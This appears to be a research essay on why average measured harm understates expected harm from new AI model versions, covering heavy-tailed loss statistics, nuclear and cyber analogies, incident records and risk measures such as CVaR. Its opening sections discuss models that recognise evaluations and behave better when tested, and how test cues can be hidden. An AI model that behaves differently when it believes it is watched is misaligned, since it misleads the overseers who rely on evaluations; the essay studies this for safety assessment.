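Anthropic says it does not train models directly against its alignment audits or monitoring. When one of these reveals a subtle problem, its researchers build a separate, simpler test that reproduces the problem, try out fixes on that test, and train the model on a third set of examples that differs from both. Before releasing Mythos Preview, the company added training tasks that penalised destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra permissions. It deliberately made these tasks different from its evaluations and developed them without checking their effect on any evaluation. It says there is a low risk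 that Mythos Preview merely learned to pass the alignment tests.

These sensible precautions probably prevent the crudest form of the problem, but they don't remove it, because developers still choose what to fix based on audits and monitoring. Anthropic notes that repeatedly adjusting a model in response to test results can have much the same effect as training on the tests. Patching also does the least for failures too rare to appear in a test, so these may persist from one version to the next even as the detected failures decrease.

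### When newer versions recognise the tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and newer models are better at detecting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's, though the lowest Anthropic score came from a small model.

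Measured failure rates could fall from one version to the next just because newer versions are better at detecting tests. Suppose two versions both fail on 1% of the tasks they classify as real and 0.1% of those they classify as tests. The older one detects half of its tests, so its measured failure rate is 0.55%. The newer one detects 90%, so its measured rate is 0.19%. It looks almost three times as safe, although the two are equally dangerous in use.

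How much this happens in practice depends on whether models act on what they recognise, and recent findings disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) mentions an earlier study of 25 models, in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two conditions.

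Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested does affect behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Mythos Preview that represent this awareness, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Williams and colleagues had a monitor model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 100, how far thoughts about oversight influenced its decisions. The average was 50.5 in tests for scheming and 72.7 in tests for cheating, against 0.08 in real use. These ratings are one model's judgements of another's reasoning, but the gap between tests and real use is very large.

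The distortion may be modest for most models and behaviours, but it could be largest in tests for the most serious misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The bias can also go the other way, since a model may behave worse if it decides its actions have no real consequences.

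Some tests of newer models have a related weakness. Testers write the first part of a transcript as if the model had already misbehaved, then check whether it continues to misbehave. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possible reasons why newer models do better on these tests. They may be more inclined to correct course, which is what the testers want to measure, but they may also have noticed that somebody else wrote the earlier text or that the scenario is a test.

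Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In its reasoning, the model mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of the scheming tests, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

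This is strong evidence that replays look real, but it comes from the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A developer testing a new version has to use conversations with its predecessor. Li and colleagues found that transcripts keep traces of the model that wrote them. Models from every company rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural, and differences between companies' models remained even after the researchers rewrote the last nine messages. Versions from the same company are probably more alike, so the traces may matter less. Still, a capable new version might notice that it did not write the earlier replies attributed to it.

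GPT-5.2 already recognised almost every conventional test, so its successors can't recognise many more. They could still become more likely to behave differently when they recognise one. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on monitoring its staff's real use of a new model before release, which gives the model no test to recognise. That use is less varied and less hostile than the tests, so it is least informative about the strange or extreme situations where a severe failure might first appear.

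## When is the average of observed harms an unreliable guide to expected harm?

The average is unreliable when much of the expected harm comes from failures too rare to appear in the data. In the running example, a test of a million tasks almost never includes a catastrophe. When it doesn't include one, measured harm averages about $0.20 per task for version A and $0.03 for version B. Measured harm falls almost sevenfold from A to B, while expected harm rises by a factor of about 2.5, from $0.21 to $0.53.

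### A million tests of each version

The measured mean is an unbiased estimate. If testers repeated the million-task test of B many times, the average of all their results would approach B's true expected harm. One test in 20,000 would include a catastrophe, and that single $10 billion loss would add $10,000 per task to the result:

(19,999 × $0.03 + 1 × $10,000.03) / 20,000 ≈ $0.53

But a developer runs the test once, and the result is below $0.53 more than 99.99% of the time. B also has no serious failure in 82% of tests, and its result is then about $0.01. If a developer tests each version once, B gets the lower figure about 93% of the time.

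The margin of error doesn't show that the average is too low. In a typical test of B, about 100 tasks cost $100 each and the rest cost nothing. From that spread, the tester calculates a standard error (the typical distance between a test's average and the true mean) of $0.001, and reports with 95% confidence that expected harm is between $0.008 and $0.012 per task. That is about a fiftieth of the true figure. Catastrophes raise the true standard error to about $71, but the tester can't calculate this from a sample without a catastrophe.

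Even a test of 10 billion tasks would probably give an average harm of about $0.03 per task if no catastrophe occurred, or about $1.03 if one did, and neither is close to the expected harm of $0.53.

### Averages of Pareto losses

Real losses come in more than three sizes. The usual model for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, call arguably the most popular of its kind. The probability that a loss X is greater than x is

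P(X > x) = (θ / x)^α, for x ≥ θ

Here θ is the smallest loss and α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, losses above $10 million are a hundredth as common as losses above $1 million. If α is 1, they are a tenth as common, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Adding up the probabilities of all possible losses gives the mean:

mean = α × θ / (α − 1), for α > 1

The mean grows without limit as α falls towards 1 and is infinite when α is 1 or less. The variance, which the usual margin of error depends on, is infinite when α is 2 or less.

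Most losses are smaller than the mean. Putting the mean into the first formula shows that the share of losses below it is

1 − ((α − 1) / α)^α

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the mean is three times the smallest loss, and about 81% of losses are below the mean. Averaging many losses does not fully remove this tendency to fall below the mean. For an exponent α between 1 and 2, the average of a very large sample is too low about 1/α of the time, which is 67% at 1.5 and 80% at 1.25. The average is still unbiased, because overestimates are less frequent but larger.

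The average also converges slowly to the expected loss. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how far the total of n losses typically strays from its expected value. For ordinary data, this distance grows as √n. For the limiting distributions of sums of Pareto losses with exponent α between 1 and 2, it grows as n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the typical error of the average, which shrinks as n^(1/α − 1). When α = 1.25, the error shrinks as n^(−0.2), so cutting it tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data.

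| Tail exponent | Mean, as a multiple of the smallest loss | Losses below the mean | Share of total harm from the worst 1% of losses | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 70% | 5% | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | 81% | 22% | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | 87% | 40% | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | 93% | 66% | 100 billion times |

These rates apply to large samples, and Taleb finds that the averages of small Pareto samples settle still more slowly. Even at an exponent of 3, where the variance is finite, it takes 543 losses to get an average as stable as that of 30 observations from a bell curve. At an exponent of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, it takes more than a billion losses.

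*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains why the sample average approaches the true mean slowly by dividing the true mean into a visible part, from losses up to the largest in the sample, and a hidden part, from larger losses. With 1,000 losses and a tail exponent of 1.25, the hidden part is typically about a quarter of the mean. With an exponent of 1.1, it is about half.

When the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the sample average does not converge. Chen and Wang point out that infinite means are easy to produce. For example, dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 gives a result with an infinite mean. Every sample of such numbers has a finite average, but that average tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

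### The limit on harm

One objection to models with an infinite mean is that real harm has an upper limit. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and a disaster can't kill more people than are alive. Harm with an upper limit has a finite mean, so according to this objection, an infinite mean must be a fault in the model.

An upper limit on harm guarantees that the true mean is finite, but the average of observed losses will still be a poor guide to that mean if the limit is very high and all the observed losses are far below it. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) consider this case in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. Over the observed range, the data look the same whether or not the limit exists, so an analyst who fits a Pareto tail may get an exponent below 1, which would imply an infinite mean.

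Their solution is to calculate what they call the shadow mean from a fitted distribution instead of averaging the losses. They first convert each loss Y to a new value Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

L is the smallest loss considered. When Y is much smaller than H, Z is almost equal to Y, so the conversion hardly changes the data. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. The analyst fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the Z values, which gives the exponent α and a scale σ, and then converts back. If the fit holds for all losses above L, the shadow mean is

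L + (H − L) × e^c × c^α × Γ(1 − α, c), where c = α × σ / H

Γ is the incomplete gamma function, which standard software can calculate. Suppose losses start at $1 million and have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.5.

| Largest possible loss | Shadow mean |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | about $560 million |
| $1 trillion | about $1.8 billion |
| $10 trillion | about $5.6 billion |

With a limit of $1 trillion, half of all samples of 100 losses would average less than about $350 million, a fifth of the shadow mean.

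With a limit on losses, the mean is finite, but it depends on a limit that no observed loss has come close to, and raising that limit tenfold roughly triples the mean. The mean also depends on how the distribution behaves near the limit. With a limit of $1 trillion, cutting the Pareto distribution off sharply gives a mean of $1.0 billion, while counting every larger loss as exactly $1 trillion gives $2.0 billion. (Taleb and Cirillo write that a sharp cut-off gives a higher mean than their method, but in this example their formula gives a higher mean than the sharp cut-off.) The shadow mean is a better estimate than the plain average if the tail has the fitted shape up to the limit, which the data can't confirm.

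Researchers have applied the method to wars and pandemics, using the world's population as the limit. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) found that the shadow standard deviation of war deaths was almost three times that of the recorded data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) makes the same argument about pandemics, whose death tolls also look as if they had an infinite mean.

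In reply to the objection, Chen and Wang say they use infinite-mean models because these often fit recorded losses better. They also warn that imposing a limit on losses can give varying or even misleading results. But an infinite expected harm doesn't help an assessor compare two model versions. The assessor needs some limit, and it makes sense to report the mean under several limits.

### Nuclear accidents

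Nuclear power is probably the best-documented case of accidents becoming less frequent while the worst ones became more costly. From a database of 174 accidents, Wheatley and colleagues counted the number of accidents per operating reactor that caused at least $20 million in damage, then fitted separate distributions to the losses before and after 1980.

The nuclear accident rate fell from the 1970s, dropped significantly around the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and then stayed at roughly 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year. The median loss also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But before 1980 the frequency of losses declined exponentially with their size, which makes extreme losses very unlikely. After 1980 losses followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.55, under which a loss ten times as large is only about 3.5 times as rare.

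The mean loss after 1980 depends on the largest possible loss. If no accident could cost more than the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Wheatley and colleagues put the expected annual loss at about $1.5 billion, with a standard deviation of $8 billion. If an accident could cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the expected annual loss is about $5.5 billion. Since they expect about one accident a year, these are also rough estimates of the mean loss per accident. An exponential distribution that fits the pre-1980 median would have a mean of about $400 million. So the median loss fell by a factor of nearly four while the mean rose by a similar factor, even with the lower limit on losses.

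The evidence that the tail is heavy is stronger than the evidence that it grew heavier. Only 44 of the large accidents happened before 1980 and 59 after. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the researchers seem to have chosen 1980 after noticing a change in the data, which makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. They also suggest that plants began reporting more small accidents after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved.

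Some nuclear experts object to pooling accident data because every reactor is different and the industry fixes the faults that each accident exposes. An AI developer could object to pooling data across model versions for the same reasons. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of people and companies that also learn from accidents. This is a reasonable defence of pooling, but the resulting forecasts are imprecise. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but the version published in 2017 changed the period to 60 to 150 years.

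Safety work may also have helped more than these figures suggest. Trout and colleagues describe how nuclear operators responded to Three Mile Island by setting up an institute that pools incident data and inspects plants, with insurance discounts for good results. Serious incidents such as partial core melts then declined sharply. Both accounts can be right, since a few extreme accidents can make up most of the cost even when serious incidents are rarer.

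### Cyber losses

Records of cyber losses contain many more events. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the mean loss was about 160 times the median and larger than 90% of losses. About 5% of losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), the mean loss from 719 malicious data breaches was 47 times the median, and some kinds of loss appeared to have tails heavy enough to make the mean infinite.

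Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured breaches by stolen identities instead of money and found a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 across organisations of different types and sizes. At an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many breaches should expose about 27 times as many identities in total, so the average recorded breach keeps growing as records accumulate, even if the underlying risk stays the same.

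Hacking breaches seem to have grown larger over time, while other kinds of data breach stayed roughly the same size, according to *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019). An average over all breaches would partly hide that growth.

It is uncertain whether cyber losses have an infinite mean. The data breach study found that a Pareto tail with an upper limit and a lognormal tail fitted equally well, and a lognormal distribution always has a finite mean. The loss figures from the 2022 study also depart from a pure Pareto tail, which has a constant exponent. The implied exponent rises from about 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million to about 0.9 between $100 million and $1 billion. The evidence on banks' losses from errors, fraud and system failures is similarly uncertain. Chen and Wang cite exponent estimates for eight lines of business, of which six were below 1 but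 only two were significantly so.

The plain average is still unreliable despite this uncertainty, because a lognormal distribution wide enough to fit these losses also gets much of its mean from rare, large values. We can't tell from the data how far the true mean is above the average.

### AI incident records

AI incident records can't yet support a fit of this kind, mainly because they rarely include the cost of each incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, one of the largest collections, rates the severity of each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, but these ratings only put incidents in order. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 version with 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them had a rating of 1 and only 10 had a rating of 5. Those ten could have cost $10 million each or $10 billion each,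 and the tail exponent depends on that difference.

Even with dollar amounts, ten large losses would be too few. A standard method, the Hill estimator, uses the k largest losses:

α ≈ 1 / [(1/k) × Σⱼ ln(Xⱼ / Xₖ)]

Xⱼ is the j-th largest loss, and Xₖ is the smallest of the k largest losses. The estimate's standard error is about α/√k. If ten losses gave an estimate of 1, the true exponent could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.6. The mean is infinite at 0.4, but at 1.6 the mean is less than three times the smallest loss in the tail.

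Selective reporting could also bias the result. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps by which an incident reaches a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Sudden, dramatic incidents are likely to pass all these steps, while slow or widely spread harms are not. When small losses go unreported, the tail looks heavier than it is, which is one reason Wheatley and colleagues ignored nuclear losses below $20 million. When large but diffuse harms go unreported, the tail looks lighter than it is.

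The number of incidents is also uncertain. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that studying trends across incidents requires a common classification and reporting system.

Self-driving cars have some of the most systematic incident records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial". The number of incidents had levelled off, but weighting them by severity gave an upward trend (p = 0.078). This is weak evidence of the pattern seen in nuclear power, because three incidents could easily produce such a trend by chance.

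Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI. Losses paid under those policies may never be recorded as AI losses, which would limit insurers' usefulness as a source of dollar figures. Agents are also changing quickly. The length of task they can complete was doubling about every four months, so by the time anyone had collected enough losses to estimate the tail of the loss distribution, most of those losses would come from versions that few people still used.

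### Catastrophes with causes of their own

When large losses are scarce, analysts often fit a curve to the small ones and extend it. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) does this for cyber catastrophes. There are too few catastrophes to test for a Pareto-like tail, so the paper assumes that small and large events follow the same distribution. That assumption fails if catastrophes have causes that small events don't share.

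Versions A and B show how extrapolating from smaller failures can mislead. For A, a straight line through the rates of minor and serious failures, plotted against their costs on logarithmic scales, predicts one $10 billion catastrophe in 100 billion tasks, which is ten times the true rate. The same method predicts about one in 160 billion for B, which is one-eighth of the true rate. B actually causes fifty times as many catastrophes as A, but the lines predict that it causes fewer. B's catastrophes come from its control of systems that A never touched, and the effect of that control can't be inferred from B's smaller failures.

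*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes modelling the two kinds of failure separately. A loss comes from an ordinary distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a heavy-tailed one with a small probability ε. An analyst might take the ordinary distribution from similar machines without AI. This is a more realistic model for something like B, but ε and the tail exponent have to come from expert judgement until there are enough extreme failures to estimate them.

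Nuclear accidents provide some evidence of a separate mechanism. Wheatley and colleagues found that the four largest releases of radiation formed a cluster well above the sizes expected from the pattern of smaller ones. They call such events dragon-kings and suggest that past a certain point one failure triggers the next until nobody can control the accident. The statistical support is modest, because it rests on 15 releases (p = 0.04) and their tests on damage costs gave p-values of about 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* also concludes that the largest accidents are dragon-kings, but notes that the shape of the data weakened its tests.

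A separate mechanism may be easier to prevent than a general tendency to fail. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, attribute 95% of the risk to factors they class as exogenous. They calculate that reactor designs focused on those factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the worldwide fleet.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether small errors predict large ones in language models. Judges scored the answers of 21 open models to 10,000 factual questions on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). Wang fitted a curve to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 models and too high for none, and only four were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number.

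This was mostly because hard questions made errors of every size more severe, an effect that could not be seen on the easy questions. The kind of error changed too. About 71% of mild errors were failures to recall a fact correctly, while fabrications were the largest group of severe errors, at 39%. The curves were slightly better at ranking the models, but the correlation with the actual ranking was only 0.44.

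Wang's results are good evidence against extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones, as a developer does when a new version takes on harder work than its predecessor. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the scale stops at 4 and measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does. The fitted curves are also sensitive to the scale, and merging its nine levels into five almost completely reshuffled the ranking of the models. Forecasts that extrapolate query risk have a related weakness, because they can't account for a dangerous kind of input that is missing from the test set.

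### Failures that happen together

Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so one flaw can cause losses for many users at once. This doesn't change expected harm if each user's chance of a loss and the size of that loss stay the same. But it makes past losses a much worse guide to expected harm.

Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected total loss is $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, ten years of records will contain about ten losses, enough for a rough estimate. If the losses instead come from a flaw that hits every business at once, ten years of records have a 99% chance of containing no losses. In the remaining cases, the records will usually show one year with a loss of $1 billion. The 10,000 business-years then provide only ten independent observations.

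People also make the same mistakes as one another, but Trout and colleagues point out that nobody updates all employees' minds at once, as a developer can with a model. They compare a defect at a major AI provider to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update cost the US tens of billions of dollars. They also warn that losses can grow when they occur together. A catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Clustering would then raise expected harm as well as make it harder to measure.

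Using several companies' models may help less than it appears to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one possible reason, but any sensible forecaster would get surprising events wrong, so even unrelated models would have somewhat correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that measures of agreement depend on the chosen questions and on how much agreement researchers would expect from independent models. The forecasting result is therefore weak evidence about how often different companies' agents would fail together.

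Individual customers have little reason to solve this problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared system can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave everyone worse off because the failures coincide. A business that picks the model with the lowest average loss is choosing sensibly for itself, but if its competitors all pick the same model, that average is a poor guide to losses in a bad year.

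### When the mean is reliable

The mean is reliable when the expected total harm in the data is much larger than any single loss could be. Suppose no task can cost more than M and the true mean is μ. The standard error of the average over n independent tasks is then at most √(M × μ / n). To keep it within 10% of the mean, it is enough that

n ≥ 100 × M / μ

If a shop's support agent can refund at most $100 per conversation, and the shop loses $0.10 per conversation on average, the shop needs 100,000 conversations to estimate that average. Version B can cause up to $10 billion of harm in one task and causes $0.53 per task on average, so estimating its average harm with the same precision takes about 1.9 trillion tasks.

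M has to be a real limit on losses, such as a spending cap that the model can't get around. The largest loss so far can't serve as M, because in a heavy-tailed distribution the next record can be many times larger. If losses have no firm limit, the average is still reliable when the tail exponent is well above 2 and there are enough large losses to estimate that exponent.

One simple check is to divide the largest loss by the total. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* explains that if the mean is finite, this share shrinks towards zero as independent data accumulate. Fukushima accounts for almost 60% of the total loss from 174 nuclear accidents, a clear warning that the average may be unreliable. But a small share does not show that the average is reliable. In a typical million-task test of B, the largest loss is $100 out of about $10,000, or 1%, because the catastrophes that account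 for most of B's expected harm have not occurred.

The data also have to come from the same model version as the use the developer wants to predict, with the same permissions and a similar mix of tasks. If one flaw can affect many customers at once, M has to be the combined loss from that flaw, and n has to count independent events instead of tasks. Even with a $100 refund limit, a single trick that works on 50,000 shops in one night could cause a loss of $5 million or more.

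The harm from B's minor failures meets these conditions. These failures cost $100 each and average $0.01 per task, so a million independent, representative tasks are just enough to measure this harm to within 10%. Serious failures cost up to $100,000 each and add an average of $0.02 per task, so measuring their harm equally well takes about 500 million tasks.

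## Which other measures show the risk that the mean can hide?

Besides the mean, a developer can report a quantile, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), an exceedance probability, or a table of failure rates by severity. Most of these measures would show that version B is more dangerous than version A if the developer knew the true failure rates. With results from an ordinary test, they mostly make B look safer or don't distinguish the two versions, because the catastrophic failure rate is as hard to estimate for these measures as it is for the mean.

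### Quantiles

A quantile is a loss that is not exceeded in a stated share of tasks. The 99.9% quantile is the smallest amount x for which at least 99.9% of tasks cause a loss of x or less. Banks and insurers call this measure value at risk.

A fails slightly more than once in 1,000 tasks, so its 99.9% quantile is $100. B fails about once in 10,000, so more than 99.9% of its tasks cost nothing and its quantile is zero. The quantile therefore ranks A and B in the wrong order. Raising the level to 99.9999% doesn't help, since it gives $100,000 for A and $100 for B. B's catastrophes affect the quantile only at levels above 99.999999995%. Below that level, the quantile would be the same if each catastrophe cost $10 trillion instead of $10 billion.

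### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is the average harm in the worst stated fraction of cases. If Q(u) is the quantile at level u, then

CVaR = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from α to 1

For the worst 0.1% of tasks, α is 0.999. All of B's failures fall within its worst 0.1%, so its CVaR is its expected harm divided by 0.001, or $530. A's worst 0.1% contains all its serious and catastrophic failures and nearly all its minor ones, and A's CVaR is about $210.

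CVaR ranks A and B correctly because it includes the size of the largest losses. But at this level it is almost exactly 1,000 times the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean, and calculating it requires the same unknown catastrophe rate. In tests without a catastrophe, the measured CVaR would average about $200 for A and $30 for B.

(Some papers define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile. B's quantile is zero, so that definition would average all of its tasks and give $0.53, against $210 for A. The two definitions agree only when few cases are exactly at the quantile.)

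### Exceedance probability

An exceedance probability is the chance that harm over a stated period exceeds a stated amount. It is probably the easiest of the measures to explain to a decision-maker. If tasks are independent and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N tasks is about 1 − e^(−Np). Over 10 billion tasks, that is about 1% for A and 39% for B.

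Whether A or B looks riskier depends on the threshold chosen. A's ordinary failures cost about $2 billion over 10 billion tasks, so A's total is practically certain to exceed $1 billion, while B's has only a 39% chance of doing so. With a threshold of $5 billion, A's chance drops to 1% and B's is still 39%. A threshold meant to detect catastrophes should therefore apply to the harm from a single incident, or be well above the total cost of ordinary failures.

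Quantiles and CVaR also become more informative when they describe a whole run of 10 billion tasks.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% quantile for one task | $100 | $0 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of tasks | $210 | $530 |
| Median total for a run | $2 billion | $300 million |
| 99% quantile for a run | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | $12 billion | $32 billion |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe in a run | 1% | 39% |

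A's 99% quantile for a run is sensitive to small changes in how often catastrophes occur. If they were 1% more frequent, the chance of at least one in a run would pass 1% and the quantile would jump from $2 billion to $12 billion, while CVaR would hardly change.

An exceedance probability also depends on what people ask the model to do. Eshra and colleagues measured how often models give extremely long answers and found that the probabilities varied substantially with the source of the prompts. Two versions can be compared on this measure only if the threshold, the amount of use and the mix of tasks are the same, or if the developer explains how they differ.

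Estimating an exceedance probability takes no less testing than estimating the mean. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10 billion tasks is at most 1%, testers would need about 3 trillion tests without a catastrophe.

### Failure rates by severity

A table of failure rates lists separately the figures that the other measures combine. A table for A and B shows that B is better at everything except the worst failures, and readers can calculate any of the other measures from the rates and severities.

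When the tests find no failures of some kind, the table shows the gap and can give an upper limit on the failure rate instead. But when the rates move in opposite directions, the table doesn't show which version is better, because someone still has to decide how many minor failures are as bad as one catastrophe.

### Tail statistics for social harms

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply CVaR to bias and other social harms in language models. They gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models then judged each answer for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the judges' ratings with a formula that leans towards the harshest judge, which gave each answer four scores from 0 to 1. With hᵢ as the score for problem i, they calculated the total as

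L = −Σᵢ ln(1 − hᵢ)

An answer that scores 0.9 for bias and 0 for everything else gets a total of 2.3. With a bias score of 0.99 instead, the total is 4.6. CVaR is the average total over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts for each model. These are six of the 11 models.

| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
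| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

Ranking the models by CVaR instead of the mean swapped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in second and third place and left the other nine models where they were. The margins of error for the two that swapped overlap on both measures, so the change may be chance. The models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although Abhishek and colleagues present them as a case where CVaR changes the decision.

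The overall results don't support their claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. Whenever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The choice of judges affected the models' order more than the choice of statistic did. Switching from the mean to CVaR reversed the order of one of the 55 pairs of models, while leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed three.

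Other results show more clearly why the tail matters. Unreliable claims had the highest average harm score of the four problems for all 11 models, but in the worst 5% of prompts for each problem, bias scored highest for nine of the models. A developer who looked only at averages might work on the wrong problem first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, but the worst 5% of prompts accounted for over half of it, the largest share of any model. The share for Llama 3.1 405B was about a fifth.

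Abhishek and colleagues say that these scores rank answers but don't measure the amount of harm. The logarithm stretches the top of a bounded scale, but it can't recover the difference between a hurtful answer and a disaster if both score near 1. The researchers also sampled only one answer per prompt, so their CVaR describes the worst of the common failures, which is useful for studying bias but gives little information about catastrophes.

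### Should expected harm or a limit guide decisions?

Some people think that decisions should be based on expected harm and that the only difficulty is estimating it. Others want to limit the probability of a catastrophe whatever the mean is, and safety engineers sometimes set goals of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which rules out accepting a death in exchange for many small improvements.

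The two approaches agree about A and B. Under a limit of 1% on the chance of a catastrophe in 10 billion tasks, A narrowly passes and B fails. But suppose a version C has no minor or serious failures and a 0.9% chance of causing one $1 trillion catastrophe in the same number of tasks. C passes the limit, although its expected harm is $9 billion, compared with $5.3 billion for B. The best argument against using a simple limit alone is that it does not account for how far the harm exceeds the threshold.

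Supporters of limits can reply by making them stricter for larger harms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends matching the likelihood of intolerable outcomes to their severity and adding a margin of safety for uncertainty. A regulator might allow a 1% chance of at least $10 billion in harm, 0.1% for $100 billion and 0.01% for $1 trillion. C would then exceed the limit by a factor of 90. A graded limit also limits the mean. If the permitted chance falls in this way at every level, and no harm can exceed $10 trillion, the expected harm from catastrophes can't be more than about $790 million per run.

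The main argument for limits is that people can't average out a loss they don't survive. A society that accepts a 1% chance of an unrecoverable disaster every year has a 63% chance of suffering one within a century, even if each year's gamble looks good on average. Defenders of expected harm answer that this average understates the severity, because the harm from an unrecoverable disaster includes everything it prevents afterwards. Once that is included, the gamble no longer looks good. This answer is correct in principle, but it makes the decision depend on a severity estimate that few people would agree on.

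Limits also avoid some of the problems with heavy tails. In the earlier example of losses with a tail exponent of 0.5, raising the largest possible loss from $1 trillion to $10 trillion roughly tripled the mean but left the chance of a loss above $10 billion at about 1%. Someone who sets a limit at $10 billion therefore doesn't have to determine how bad the worst case could be. They still have to know how often losses exceed $10 billion, which is usually the larger uncertainty for a new model.

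Whoever sets a limit also has to state whose use it covers. Fifty developers who each deployed a version like A for 10 billion tasks would all meet the 1% limit, but together they would have a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe, the same as for B alone. Expected harm doesn't have this problem because it adds up across developers.

Another objection to limits is that they don't account for what the model replaces. A hospital might reject a system with a 2% chance of a disaster and keep older software with a 5% chance because nobody had applied the limit to it. Comparing both systems under the same rule would fix this. Expected harm seems the better guide when losses are recoverable and possible to estimate. Otherwise, a graded limit is a sensible addition.

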